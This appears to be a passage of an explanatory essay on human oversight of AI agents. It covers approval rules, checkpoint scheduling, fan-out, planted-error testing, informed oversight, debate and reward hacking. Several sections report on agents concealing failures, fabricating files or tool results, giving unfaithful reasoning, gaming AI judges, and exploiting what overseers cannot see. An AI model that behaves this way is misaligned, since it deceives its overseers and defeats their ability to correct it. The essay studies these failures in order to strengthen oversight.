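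But a good rule about detail would be hard to write. Both before and after the change, Claude Code would probably have met a requirement to make actions visible, since users could always open the full record. A rule requiring file names by default would help the technology officer but could overwhelm someone whose agent opens hundreds of files. Feng and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend testing how an interface rule affects users in case it backfires.

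A narrower rule is easier to justify when someone is about to use a power. According to Anthropic's Claude Code changelog (2026), users can review and approve actions that Claude Code has recently blocked. Since 30 October, it has refused the approval if they can't read the whole request, even if the only reason is that their terminal window is too short.

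## Deciding when to interrupt the overseer

Even a request that fits on the screen takes the overseer away from something else, so designers have to decide which requests are worth the interruption. The same applies to warnings that send the overseer from a summary to the underlying detail. Either kind of interruption helps only if something is wrong and the overseer notices it.

### A rule for asking

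Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *d* the probability that the overseer catches the error given what the screen shows, *L* the loss this would avoid, and *c* the cost of the overseer's attention. On average, asking is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

This test has the same form as the earlier one for reviewing a single action, but it applies to anything that might interrupt an overseer, including a plan or a batch of changes. It also shows what a different display would change.

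Suppose there is a 1% chance that the storage agent is about to delete the wrong folder, replacing the folder would cost $500, and the engineer's attention costs $1. If the engineer does no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, asking prevents an average loss of

0.01 × 0.136 × $500 = $0.68.

That is less than the $1 cost of asking, so the agent shouldn't ask. Suppose a better display shows whether the folder has a checked copy, which raises *d* to 50%. Asking now prevents an average loss of $2.50, so the agent should ask, even though the action and its risk haven't changed. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile when the overseer catches more than one error in five.

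An action can fail this test and still be dangerous. Deleting without asking has an expected loss of $5 per folder, and asking a poorly informed engineer barely reduces that loss. The company would do better to improve the display or have software block the deletion of any folder that has no copy.

Human attention can be a large part of the cost of running an agent. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that oversight made up 70 to 75% of one banking customer-service agent's variable running costs, compared with 20 to 25% for tokens. A better display can add to this cost if it takes longer to read. In the storage example, a display that took two and a half times as long to read would cost $2.50 in attention and cancel the whole gain.

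The rule also leaves out needless refusals. If the overseer refuses a fraction *f* of correct actions, and each such refusal costs *R*, asking is worthwhile only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R*.

Suppose that with the better display, the engineer refuses 10% of correct deletions, and each refusal wastes $20 of work. Needless refusals then cost an average of $1.98 per request. Adding the $1 of attention brings the total cost of asking to $2.98, which is more than the $2.50 it saves.

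Each request may also lower *d* for later ones through approval fatigue. Suppose the agent will make a much riskier request this afternoon, with a 5% chance of a $50,000 loss. Lowering the engineer's chance of catching that error by a tenth of a percentage point costs $2.50 on average. If a routine question this morning caused that drop, it would do more harm than good if it gained only $1.50 after the cost of attention. If the blocking rate among Anthropic's testers fell from 17% to 5% as a steady effect of the first 50 prompts, each prompt lowered it by about a quarter of a percentage point.

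### How often to look

Overseers can also look at an agent's work without waiting for a request. Thomas Sheridan's 1970 paper *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* gives a procedure for choosing how long the supervisor of a process should wait between looks. The procedure finds the interval with the highest payoff, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls at each look using the best information available. It uses Bayesian preposterior analysis, which estimates, before a piece of information is gathered, how much it is likely to improve a decision.

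A simpler model than Sheridan's illustrates the trade-off. Suppose an agent starts making a mistake *r* times an hour on average, each mistake costs *h* dollars an hour until somebody notices, and a look costs *c*. If the overseer looks every *T* hours and always notices, a mistake lasts *T*/2 hours on average, so the cost per hour is

*c*/*T* + *rhT*/2.

The total hourly cost is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*rh*). With one mistake every 50 hours, a loss of $100 for each hour a mistake goes unnoticed, and a cost of $4 per look, the overseer should look every two hours, at a total cost of $4 an hour. If mistakes became four times as common, the best interval would halve.

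An overseer who notices only half the mistakes at each look should look more often, about every 70 minutes, and the total cost rises to almost $7 an hour. This assumes each look is an independent chance to notice a mistake. An overseer who misses a mistake because the display hides it will probably miss it next time too, so looking more often won't help.

People don't necessarily choose good intervals between checks. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) had people predict a randomly varying signal, with a cost for each sample and a penalty for inaccuracy. Participants tended to avoid long gaps between samples even when those were best. It is unclear whether overseers of AI agents share this tendency, since many Claude Code users switch the checks off.

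### Placing checks in a long task

Mistakes in an agent's work can also spread, because later steps build on earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues developed a model that decides when an agent should stop and ask its user to confirm the work so far. They based it on watching eight people use three commercial agents for five tasks each. When something had gone wrong, people generally went through four stages:

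- confirmation: comparing the result with what they expected
- diagnosis: searching for the first wrong step
- correction: telling the agent what to change
- redoing: waiting while the agent repeated the work from that step

The agents' most frequent error was a mismatch between the activity list and what had happened on screen. In one case the list recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed that the agent had selected 9 July.

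For each possible position of the next check, the model estimates how long these stages would take. The estimate depends on where the first error is likely to be. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that the first error comes at the third step after a check is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. The model weights the time for diagnosis and redoing by these probabilities and adds the expected time for the rest of the task. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks with the lowest expected total. It can leave out correction time because the user has to correct every error wherever the checks are.

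The probabilities can change as the agent works. A designer might start by assuming the equivalent of nine successes and one failure, which gives the next step a 90% chance of success. After ten more successes, the estimate rises to 19 out of 20, or 95%, and the model would schedule fewer checks. But a change to a website the agent uses could suddenly make that record misleading.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The researchers planted errors at an early, middle or late step, and gave each person one extra trial without an error. The simulated agent had a nominal success rate of 87.5% to 93% per step, so it would finish about a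 third of such tasks without a mistake.

Average completion time fell from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or by 13.5%. The position of the error mattered a great deal:

| Position of the error | Change in completion time with the model's checks |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% shorter |
| Middle | About 2% shorter |
| Late | 4.5% longer |

In the shopping task, each step took 20 seconds to redo. If the first of eight steps is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo all eight, which takes 160 seconds. A check after the fourth step would cut that to 80 seconds. If only the last step is wrong, the halfway check saves no time.

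Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checks to a single check at the end, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted the flow of the task. Each confirmation took 38% less time on average because people had fewer steps to consider.

The results are good evidence for checking in the middle of a task when the agent makes many mistakes that spread. They are weaker evidence for the model's exact schedule, because no group had checks at simple regular intervals. An agent that rarely fails would need fewer checks, and those checks would save less time.

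The model also counts only time, so it treats a wrong deletion like a wrong item in a shopping cart. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks for high-stakes actions in the future. And the model assumes that a check reveals any error, which amounts to setting *d* to 1. But the eight people observed failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they saw that something was wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself.

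### What should trigger a request

A schedule based on time and average success rates can miss a consequential action, so an agent also needs triggers that depend on what it is about to do. Many users want an agent to ask before it takes an irreversible action that reaches other people. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer, for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent wrote an e-mail to a professor and sent it without showing a preview.

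| Task | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Wish to approve first, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an e-mail | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said the riskiest part of the e-mail task was that the agent didn't ask for confirmation before sending the message. One had told the agent to send the message once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, which is users' regret over an action they hadn't authorised, even if the agent did it competently. The reaction was milder in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had also saved a file.

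However, the agent's weaker performance on the e-mail task probably explains some of the regret. Students rated that task the least successful of the five, at 3.70 out of 5, while the others scored at least 4.30. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether students wanted approval because the action was irreversible, because the recipient was an outsider or for some other reason. In the assignment task, the agent only recommended which assignment to submit, so the task tested trust in its advice more than in its actions. And wanting a preview doesn't show that students would have found mistakes in it.

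Other triggers respond to signs that something is wrong. Each has blind spots, as the storage agent illustrates.

| Trigger | How it fails |
|---|---|
| Irreversibility: nobody could undo the action | It misses an action that seems reversible only because the check ignores an earlier one, such as compressing the photographs after clearing the version history |
| External effects: the action reaches people outside the company | It misses internal damage, such as the deletion of `projects`, and interrupts constantly if the agent's job is to answer customers |
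| Agent uncertainty: the agent reports doubt | It misses confident mistakes, such as taking the copy of `projects-old` for a copy of `projects` |
| Departure from plan: the agent drops or changes a step | It misses errors that fit the plan, and interrupts for sensible changes |
| Automatic flag: software detects a suspicious action | It misses dangers the software doesn't recognise, and most flags may be false alarms when harm is rare |
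| Random sample: the overseer reviews an action picked by chance | It misses most rare errors, and may come too late to prevent the ones it finds |

Irreversibility and external effects are signs that *L* may be large, while uncertainty, departures and flags are signs that *p* may be high. Random samples don't depend on any of these signs, so they can reveal kinds of error nobody thought to look for. They also help the company estimate *p*. None of the triggers raises *d*, so the engineer still needs to see which folders have copies.

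A flag can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and software flags 90% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. It will flag about 41 actions in 10,000, of which about one will be harmful. But a flag raises *p* from 0.01% to about 2.2%. If the possible loss is $500, asking about a flagged action prevents an average loss of about $1.50 even when *d* is 13.6%. Asking about an unflagged action prevents an average loss of less than a cent, even when *d* is 50%.

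The triggers therefore work best together. The storage agent could stop once before its deletions, which nobody could reverse, and also whenever software flags something. The engineer could review a few random jobs each week for errors that both triggers miss.

### When the overseer is already waiting

How much an interruption disrupts the overseer depends on what they are doing. It may be only a small disruption for someone already waiting for the agent, but many waits are awkwardly short. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten often watched the agent for errors, though this could feel like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and some stayed absorbed in it longer than they intended. Participants couldn't plan how to use the wait because they couldn't predict whether the agent would need seconds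 or an hour.

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a side panel called Sidecar. It lists decisions the agent has made without instructions, suggests ideas to explore, and answers users' questions. It can't change the agent's work, and users can ignore it. Sixteen people each did one task with the panel and one without it, either making short videos or building small web tools.

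The median wait was 72 seconds with the panel and 76 without it. Participants spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs with the panel and 35% without it. With the panel, they also felt more involved in what the agent was doing, and six noticed unwanted decisions while it was still working. One participant realised partway through that the agent was building the wrong game and intervened. Without the panel, that person did not understand what the agent was doing until the finished screen appeared.

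However, the median rating of mental demand doubled, from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Participants had to work out how each suggestion related to the agent's current work. One said new suggestions kept arriving while they were still thinking about the last one. A designer didn't want to hear about algorithms she had deliberately left to the agent, and would have preferred to know where it got its fonts and spacing.

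The study didn't measure how many of the agent's errors people caught, and five participants said novelty had contributed to their engagement. Still, when the possible loss is small, a list of decisions that overseers can ignore is a useful alternative to a prompt. It suits the storage agent's choice of archive format but not its deletions, because they would go ahead if an engineer ignored the list.

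### Overseeing several agents

Some people spend their waiting time supervising other agents. Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can manage, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, describe it as a measure of how far robots extend a user's attention. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring it back to its best. Fan-out is then

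neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If an agent can run for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6, because the overseer has time to deal with five other agents while one runs.

The estimate depends on the standard of work. A stricter standard shortens the neglect time, because the overseer has to return sooner to keep performance from dropping below it. The estimate also assumes that the agents are alike and independent. For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can run unattended long enough for the person to attend to all the others. If one of the six agents can run for only 10 minutes, the group is unmanageable, since the other five need 20 minutes of attention.

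Six agents is an upper limit that leaves the overseer no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each agent in the example takes up a sixth of the overseer's time, so the overseer can have at most four agents and stay below 70%.

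Agents' requests for help also rarely arrive evenly spaced, and when two overlap, one agent has to wait. If running times and interaction times are exponentially distributed with means of 20 and 4 minutes, the standard formula for this kind of queue gives an average wait per request of nearly six minutes with six agents and about two and a half with four, though some waits will be much longer.

When the overseer turns to an agent, they need time to remember what that agent was doing and find out what has changed. Crandall and colleagues point out that a robot's performance may keep falling during this time. If regaining context takes two minutes, the interaction time becomes six minutes and the fan-out falls to 20/6 + 1, or about 4.3.

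The overseer may also not realise that an agent needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of delay, queues and loss of situation awareness, to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With four minutes of waiting in the original example, the result is 20/8 + 1 = 3.5, so the overseer can manage three agents. Cummings and Mitchell applied their version to an experiment in which people supervised four simulated drones. Waiting lowered the estimated capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators didn't notice that a drone needed attention. Even in a highly automated system, where operators handled only exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%. These percentages come from a simulated military mission and may not apply to office work.

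An AI agent's performance may not drop visibly when it needs attention. For oversight, neglect time therefore has to mean how long the agent can run before it might do something irreversible. For an agent with permission to delete, that may be seconds. Making the agent stop and wait before each deletion lets an overseer safely ignore it for longer, but each stop adds to the overseer's queue.

Overseers may also not be free to focus on other work while an agent runs alone. One participant in Pu and colleagues' study described constantly checking on the agent while doing something else, with their vigilance "everywhere". A person with six agents may be checking on five of them this way while attending to the sixth.

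### Testing reviewers with planted errors

All these calculations depend on *d*, the overseer's chance of catching an error, which a company can't learn from approval rates alone. Pan argues in The Business Times that banks need evidence of where human checks catch serious problems and where they only add delay.

The company can get such evidence by planting errors. From time to time, it replaces a real request with one that contains a known mistake and records whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic did this once per session in its experiment. In ordinary work, the software must prevent an approval of the false request from having any effect, and notify the reviewer immediately afterwards that the request was planted, so that nobody acts on false information.

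The planted errors should resemble those the company worries about. For the storage agent, they might include a folder with a name similar to its neighbour's, a plan without the step that checks the copies, and a report with a larger saving than the bill shows. A command to erase the whole disk would be easy to spot and make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. The company also needs to record how often reviewers refuse requests it knows to be sound.

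Measuring one reviewer's performance takes many tests. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors has an estimated *d* of 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. If one request in a hundred contains a planted error, 20 tests take 2,000 requests. A company can get a useful figure sooner by combining the results of several reviewers who use the same display, although the combined figure could hide a reviewer who has stopped checking.

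Planting errors may also increase the share of errors reviewers catch while the tests are running, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. This helps if the tests continue, but a single week of testing may overestimate the share reviewers catch during the rest of the year. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted requests, or start to treat every strange request as a test and carelessly click through a real one.

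The company can update the rule with the measured *d*. If it designed the storage agent's requests for an overseer who catches half the errors, but finds by planting errors that the engineer catches 15%, each request with a 1% risk of a $500 loss saves 75 cents on average and costs a dollar. The company should find out whether the engineer lacks evidence, time or interest before it adds more requests.

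## Judging an agent that knows more than its overseer

An engineer with a clear display and plenty of time may still approve a harmful deletion if only the agent has the information that reveals the harm. This gap in knowledge is likely to widen as agents take on work their overseers couldn't do, and as overseers lose skills they no longer practise. More detail helps only if the overseer can understand it. In a theoretical study of how AI systems learn from human feedback, Lang and Emmons (2024) point out that people may see only part of what a system sees, and that even people who see everything may not understand it well enough to give correct ratings.

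### The informed oversight problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the informed oversight problem. It is clearest in training, when an overseer rates an agent's actions and the agent learns to take actions that get high ratings. To reward good actions, the overseer needs access to what the agent knows about them.

The Arbital encyclopedia entry *Informed oversight* states the problem formally. Suppose an action *y* has a true value of *U*(*y*) to the overseer, who gives it a reward of *B*(*y*). The overseer's mistakes do little damage if the agent can't predict them, because the agent's best estimate of *B*(*y*) then equals its best estimate of *U*(*y*), and the action with the highest expected reward is also the one it expects to be most valuable. But if the agent knows something the overseer has missed, the two estimates differ, and the agent can get more reward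 by choosing an action that the overseer overrates.

The problem remains even if the overseer is more intelligent than the agent. Suppose an agent has to write an original story and copies one from an obscure book. Even a brilliant overseer might have to search every book ever published to discover the copying, while the agent needed to know only one.

Suppose the agent in the storage job proposes to delete an encryption key, a code that makes scrambled files readable. The key costs $240 a year, and nobody has used it to store a new file for two years. The overseer sees the whole command and the key's name and age. But earlier in the job, the agent opened one of 4,000 configuration files and found that the company's 2019 contracts are readable only with this key. Losing them would cost $200,000.

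| Action | Value as the overseer sees it | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the key | $0 | $0 |
| Delete the key | $240 a year | −$200,000 |

If overseers rate actions like this one by what they can see, training will teach the agent to delete such keys. The agent doesn't have to intend harm for this to happen, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns high ratings.

An overseer who refused every action they couldn't fully justify would also rule out useful ones. For example, an agent might learn from thousands of jobs that copying folders in a certain order causes fewer failures, even if no one can explain why. Christiano argues that an agent limited to actions its overseer understands would be less capable than agents built by less careful developers, so developers would be under pressure to drop the restriction.

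Rewarding results has a different weakness. Nobody may open the 2019 contracts for years, so deleting the key would look like a success. In one of Christiano's examples, an owner rewards an agent whenever a computer system seems not to have been attacked. The agent then gets the same reward whether it protects the system or the owner fails to notice an attack.

The overseer could also ask for an explanation. Christiano suggested adding a bonus to the agent's reward for explanations that tell the overseer more about the action. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, objects that a good explanation sometimes lowers the overseer's rating of the action. Suppose the overseer would rate deleting the key at 240, but would give it a large negative rating if the agent mentioned the contracts. If the bonus is at most 50, the agent gets more reward for deleting the key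 without mentioning them.

An overseer who can't get the missing knowledge can still use a power that requires less of it. The company could forbid agents to delete keys permanently but let them disable keys for a year. Whoever set that limit would need to know that nobody can recover a deleted key, but not which files depend on which key. Anyone who tried to open a contract during the year would report the problem in time to restore the key, though the limit wouldn't help if nobody tried.

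### High- and low-bandwidth overseers

Christiano's more ambitious answer is to create overseers who know more. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard question into smaller ones and passes them to AI assistants. Developers train a new model to give the same answers as this team, use copies of it as the next assistants, and repeat. The hope is that each team will know everything relevant that the model it trains knows.

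Researchers who discuss the method distinguish two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer sees rich context and might spend between 15 minutes and a day reading as much of it as possible. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only small pieces from a limited set of possible inputs, and passes other information along without looking at it. Christiano has guessed that a set of 10<sup>8</sup> possible inputs would probably be safe and that one of 10<sup>30</sup> probably wouldn't. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>8</sup> two-word phrases and 10<sup>28</sup> seven-word phrases, so even the larger set allows little more than the subject line of an e-mail.

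The reason for such a severe restriction is manipulation. A long document has room for a misleading argument that persuades an overseer to approve something harmful, and that overseer may then pass the argument on to others. If each of 1,000 overseers independently had a 0.1% chance of meeting such an argument, the chance that at least one would is

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> = 63%.

With a small enough set of inputs, developers could in principle check how a person responds to every one.

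People often use knowledge that they could not have written down beforehand and that may come to mind only when they see the whole case. A translator who sees two words at a time can't judge the tone of a letter. An engineer deciding whether to approve the deletion of a key may remember, after reading about the company's archives, that auditors sometimes ask for old contracts. If the engineer sees only "unused key", they will probably approve the deletion. Low-bandwidth overseers would need explicit procedures to replace this kind of judgement, and nobody knows how to write them for most kinds of difficult work.

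Christiano replies that people can sometimes break down judgements that seem to require seeing the whole. He describes a game in which two players argue about what a picture shows. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends narrower claims about lines and angles, until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Low-bandwidth overseers could also rely on outside experts, such as translators, for work they can't divide, but they would need a safe way to use the experts' answers.

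Supporters of high-bandwidth oversight can reply that other reviewers could screen the reasoning. If three reviewers each had an independent 1% chance of missing a manipulative argument, a majority would miss it only about 0.03% of the time. However, an argument that misleads one reviewer may well mislead the others, so the protection would be weaker than that. The two kinds of overseer also differ less than their names suggest, because dividing a job into 15-minute tasks already forces people to spell out much of their reasoning.

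These arguments concern future systems, and experiments with current agents test only parts of them. People in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved far fewer unsafe requests when they had the full log, which suggests that a person making an important decision should have rich context. The restricted view may work better for automatic checks such as Anthropic's classifier, which doesn't use the agent's explanations.

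### Judging a long job in pieces

Recursive summarisation lets people judge a summary of a text that is too long for them to read. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it for whole books. A model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. People could compare each summary with the short text it came from, without reading the book.

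The 13-million-token research run described earlier comes to nearly 10 million words. If each summary reduces 1,000 words to 100, four rounds of summarizing would reduce the run to just under 1,000 words. A reviewer could follow one path from the final text to the original in four checks, which would take less than 20 minutes at normal reading speed. Checking every summary would take about 830 hours, longer than reading the run itself, so people would have to check a sample and leave the rest to models.

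Every round also loses information. If an important fact has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has a 66% chance of surviving four. Facts that matter only in combination are especially easy to lose. One passage of the storage agent's trace might list the archive's settings, including the key the contracts need, and a much later passage might show the agent deleting an old key. "Reviewed archive settings" and "removed an unused key" would each be a fair summary of its own passage, but nobody who read only the two summaries could tell that the deleted key was the one the contracts need. The prompts in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) have a similar limitation, because a manager model merges other models' summaries of parts of a book without seeing the book.

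Researchers have since extended the idea to other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how people could judge the easier parts of work that has no clear-cut right answer, and how those judgements could be combined into a verdict on the whole. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users choose or rank options in a tree of small decisions, so non-experts can direct a complex task without understanding all of it. This makes decisions easier but doesn't supply missing facts. A user asked to choose between keeping and deleting unused keys would probably delete them.

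For tasks that don't divide neatly into parts, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the judgement by expertise. Specialists who can't identify the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one in their own field. A company lawyer could reject any plan that makes contracts unreadable without judging the rest of it, though someone would first have to realise that a lawyer should review the plan.

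### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to bring out facts the judge lacks. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. In the storage case, one system would defend deleting the key, and the other could win by pointing to the line in the configuration file about the contracts. The overseer would then have to check only that line. The opponent can find what the agent found and has a reason to reveal it. But debate works only if the truth is easier to argue convincingly than a falsehood.

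*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that early experiments with debate had mixed results. Short debates didn't help people answer questions about long texts. Later debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but without this advantage debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer lowered it by 1.3%.

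Carro and colleagues tested debate on little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, with three turns each and up to 100 words a turn. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. A total of 507 people took part across five experiments.

| Judge and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
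|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the method had no effect. The human results suggest that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but people judging alone still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two statements. The percentages in the first row are consistent with a group of 92 people. If that was the group size, the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy is about 47% to 68%.

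The researchers also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions that nobody had debated. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the increase is no evidence of a real effect. Discussion among AI judges could also do harm. In panels of similar models, outnumbered judges abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

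Debate may help more during training, because it gives the agent a reason to avoid claims that an opponent could expose. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes that accepted it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. In training without debate, reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model became better at producing wrong answers that the judge accepted, a problem known as reward hacking.

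In the debate version, a critic argued against each solution and earned the share of votes that the solution lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The two-point gain is small, but it may matter more that accuracy held up, because when nobody has the correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

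The critic could also learn to exploit the judge. Before the researchers limited the length of its critiques, it wrote longer and longer ones and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but also kept the critic from making complicated points. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by another team that improved accuracy but made reward hacking worse.

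Maths problems have definite answers, so these results may not carry over to storage plans or research reports. Debate is also likely to become less reliable as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate gave weaker overseers the best chance of success for a given gap in ability, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

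### The agent's own reports and reasoning

An agent's summary of its own work may also be wrong in the agent's favour. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures when they were prevented from completing a task. Some agents gave unsupported results or replaced sources they couldn't open, and some made up files. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research that found a model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to its action. These findings show that such failures happen, but not how often they occur in ordinary work.

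Training models to reason better doesn't necessarily make the record more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which training for stronger reasoning increased tool hallucination, which includes inventing tools and misreporting what tools returned.

Reasoning traces are still useful in 2026, but mainly for finding problems. If the storage agent's reasoning mentions the contracts, the overseer has an excellent reason to stop the deletion. If it mentions no problem, that is only weak reassurance. Suppose 2% of runs contain a serious fault, and the reasoning reveals it in half of them. When the reasoning looks clean, the probability of a fault is still

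0.01 / (0.01 + 0.98) = 1%.

Rewarding an agent for reasoning that looks good to reviewers could make this worse, because training might remove the signs of a problem without fixing it.

A separate model that summarises the work has no failure of its own to conceal, but if it reads only the agent's report, it will probably repeat any false claims in it. With access to the raw log, it could notice that the agent never opened a file it claimed to have checked. It could still miss the importance of the encryption key for the same reasons a person would.

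### When tired approval trains the agent

Mitchell and colleagues propose, but don't test, that poor oversight could reinforce itself. Tired overseers approve work that is fluent and easy to skim. If developers treat these approvals as signs of success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful review less likely. The evidence is stronger for some of these links than for others.

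| Link | Supporting evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers scrutinise less over time | Testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session | Evidence of how much scrutiny declines when people know the work and have something to lose |
| Approvals become a training signal | Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often evaluate deployed agents by users' behaviour | Evidence of how much routine approvals affect the training of agents |
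| Training favours approval over correctness | Reward rose while accuracy fell in Kenton and colleagues' training without debate | The same test with tired people as judges, on ordinary agent work |
| The resulting work weakens scrutiny further | In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, people preferred and trusted chatbots that validated them more | A test of whether agents' reports change in this way and make people review less carefully |

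Training an agent on approvals from people who rarely catch errors is risky. Suppose one in ten of the agent's plans is flawed, and overseers approve every sound plan. If they catch half the flawed plans, 5.3% of the approved plans are flawed. If they catch only 5%, the share is 9.5%, close to the 10% before review. Developers who treated those approvals as proof of good work would reward nearly every flawed plan.

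Replacing people with AI judges, which don't get tired, wouldn't necessarily break the loop, because a model can learn to exploit an AI judge, as Kenton and colleagues' baseline shows. Developers can avoid the loop by rewarding something other than approval, such as passing tests that the agent can't influence or, in line with Prat's argument, results checked later.

### Comparing the remedies

Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking summaries against raw action logs. Software can easily do much of this by matching each claim in a report to a recorded action. If the storage agent reports that it checked 40 copies and the log contains only 31 checks, the overseer can investigate the other nine. Developers could also withhold reward for reports that fail the comparison, which would reduce the agent's incentive to make false claims. But the log has to come from software that the agent can't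 edit.

Another test is to give the agent a task it can't complete, such as summarising a deleted file, and see whether it admits that it failed. This tests honesty about failure directly, but an agent that is honest about a missing file may still misreport a more complicated failure.

Developers can also check the quality of approvals before training on them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that don't get longer as the work becomes more complex. They also propose tracking whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its overseers tire, which would help test the least supported step in the loop. Both checks require monitoring people at work. Employers could misuse the data to judge performance, and overseers who know the company measures review time could leave a window open without reading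 it.

These remedies might not save the contracts. The agent would report that it deleted an unused key, and the log would match. Even alert overseers who took their time over the approval could still miss the danger. To discover it, they would need a check of which archives still depend on the key, or an opposing model with access to the same configuration files and a reason to search them. If the company has neither, it should let the agent disable the key but not delete it.
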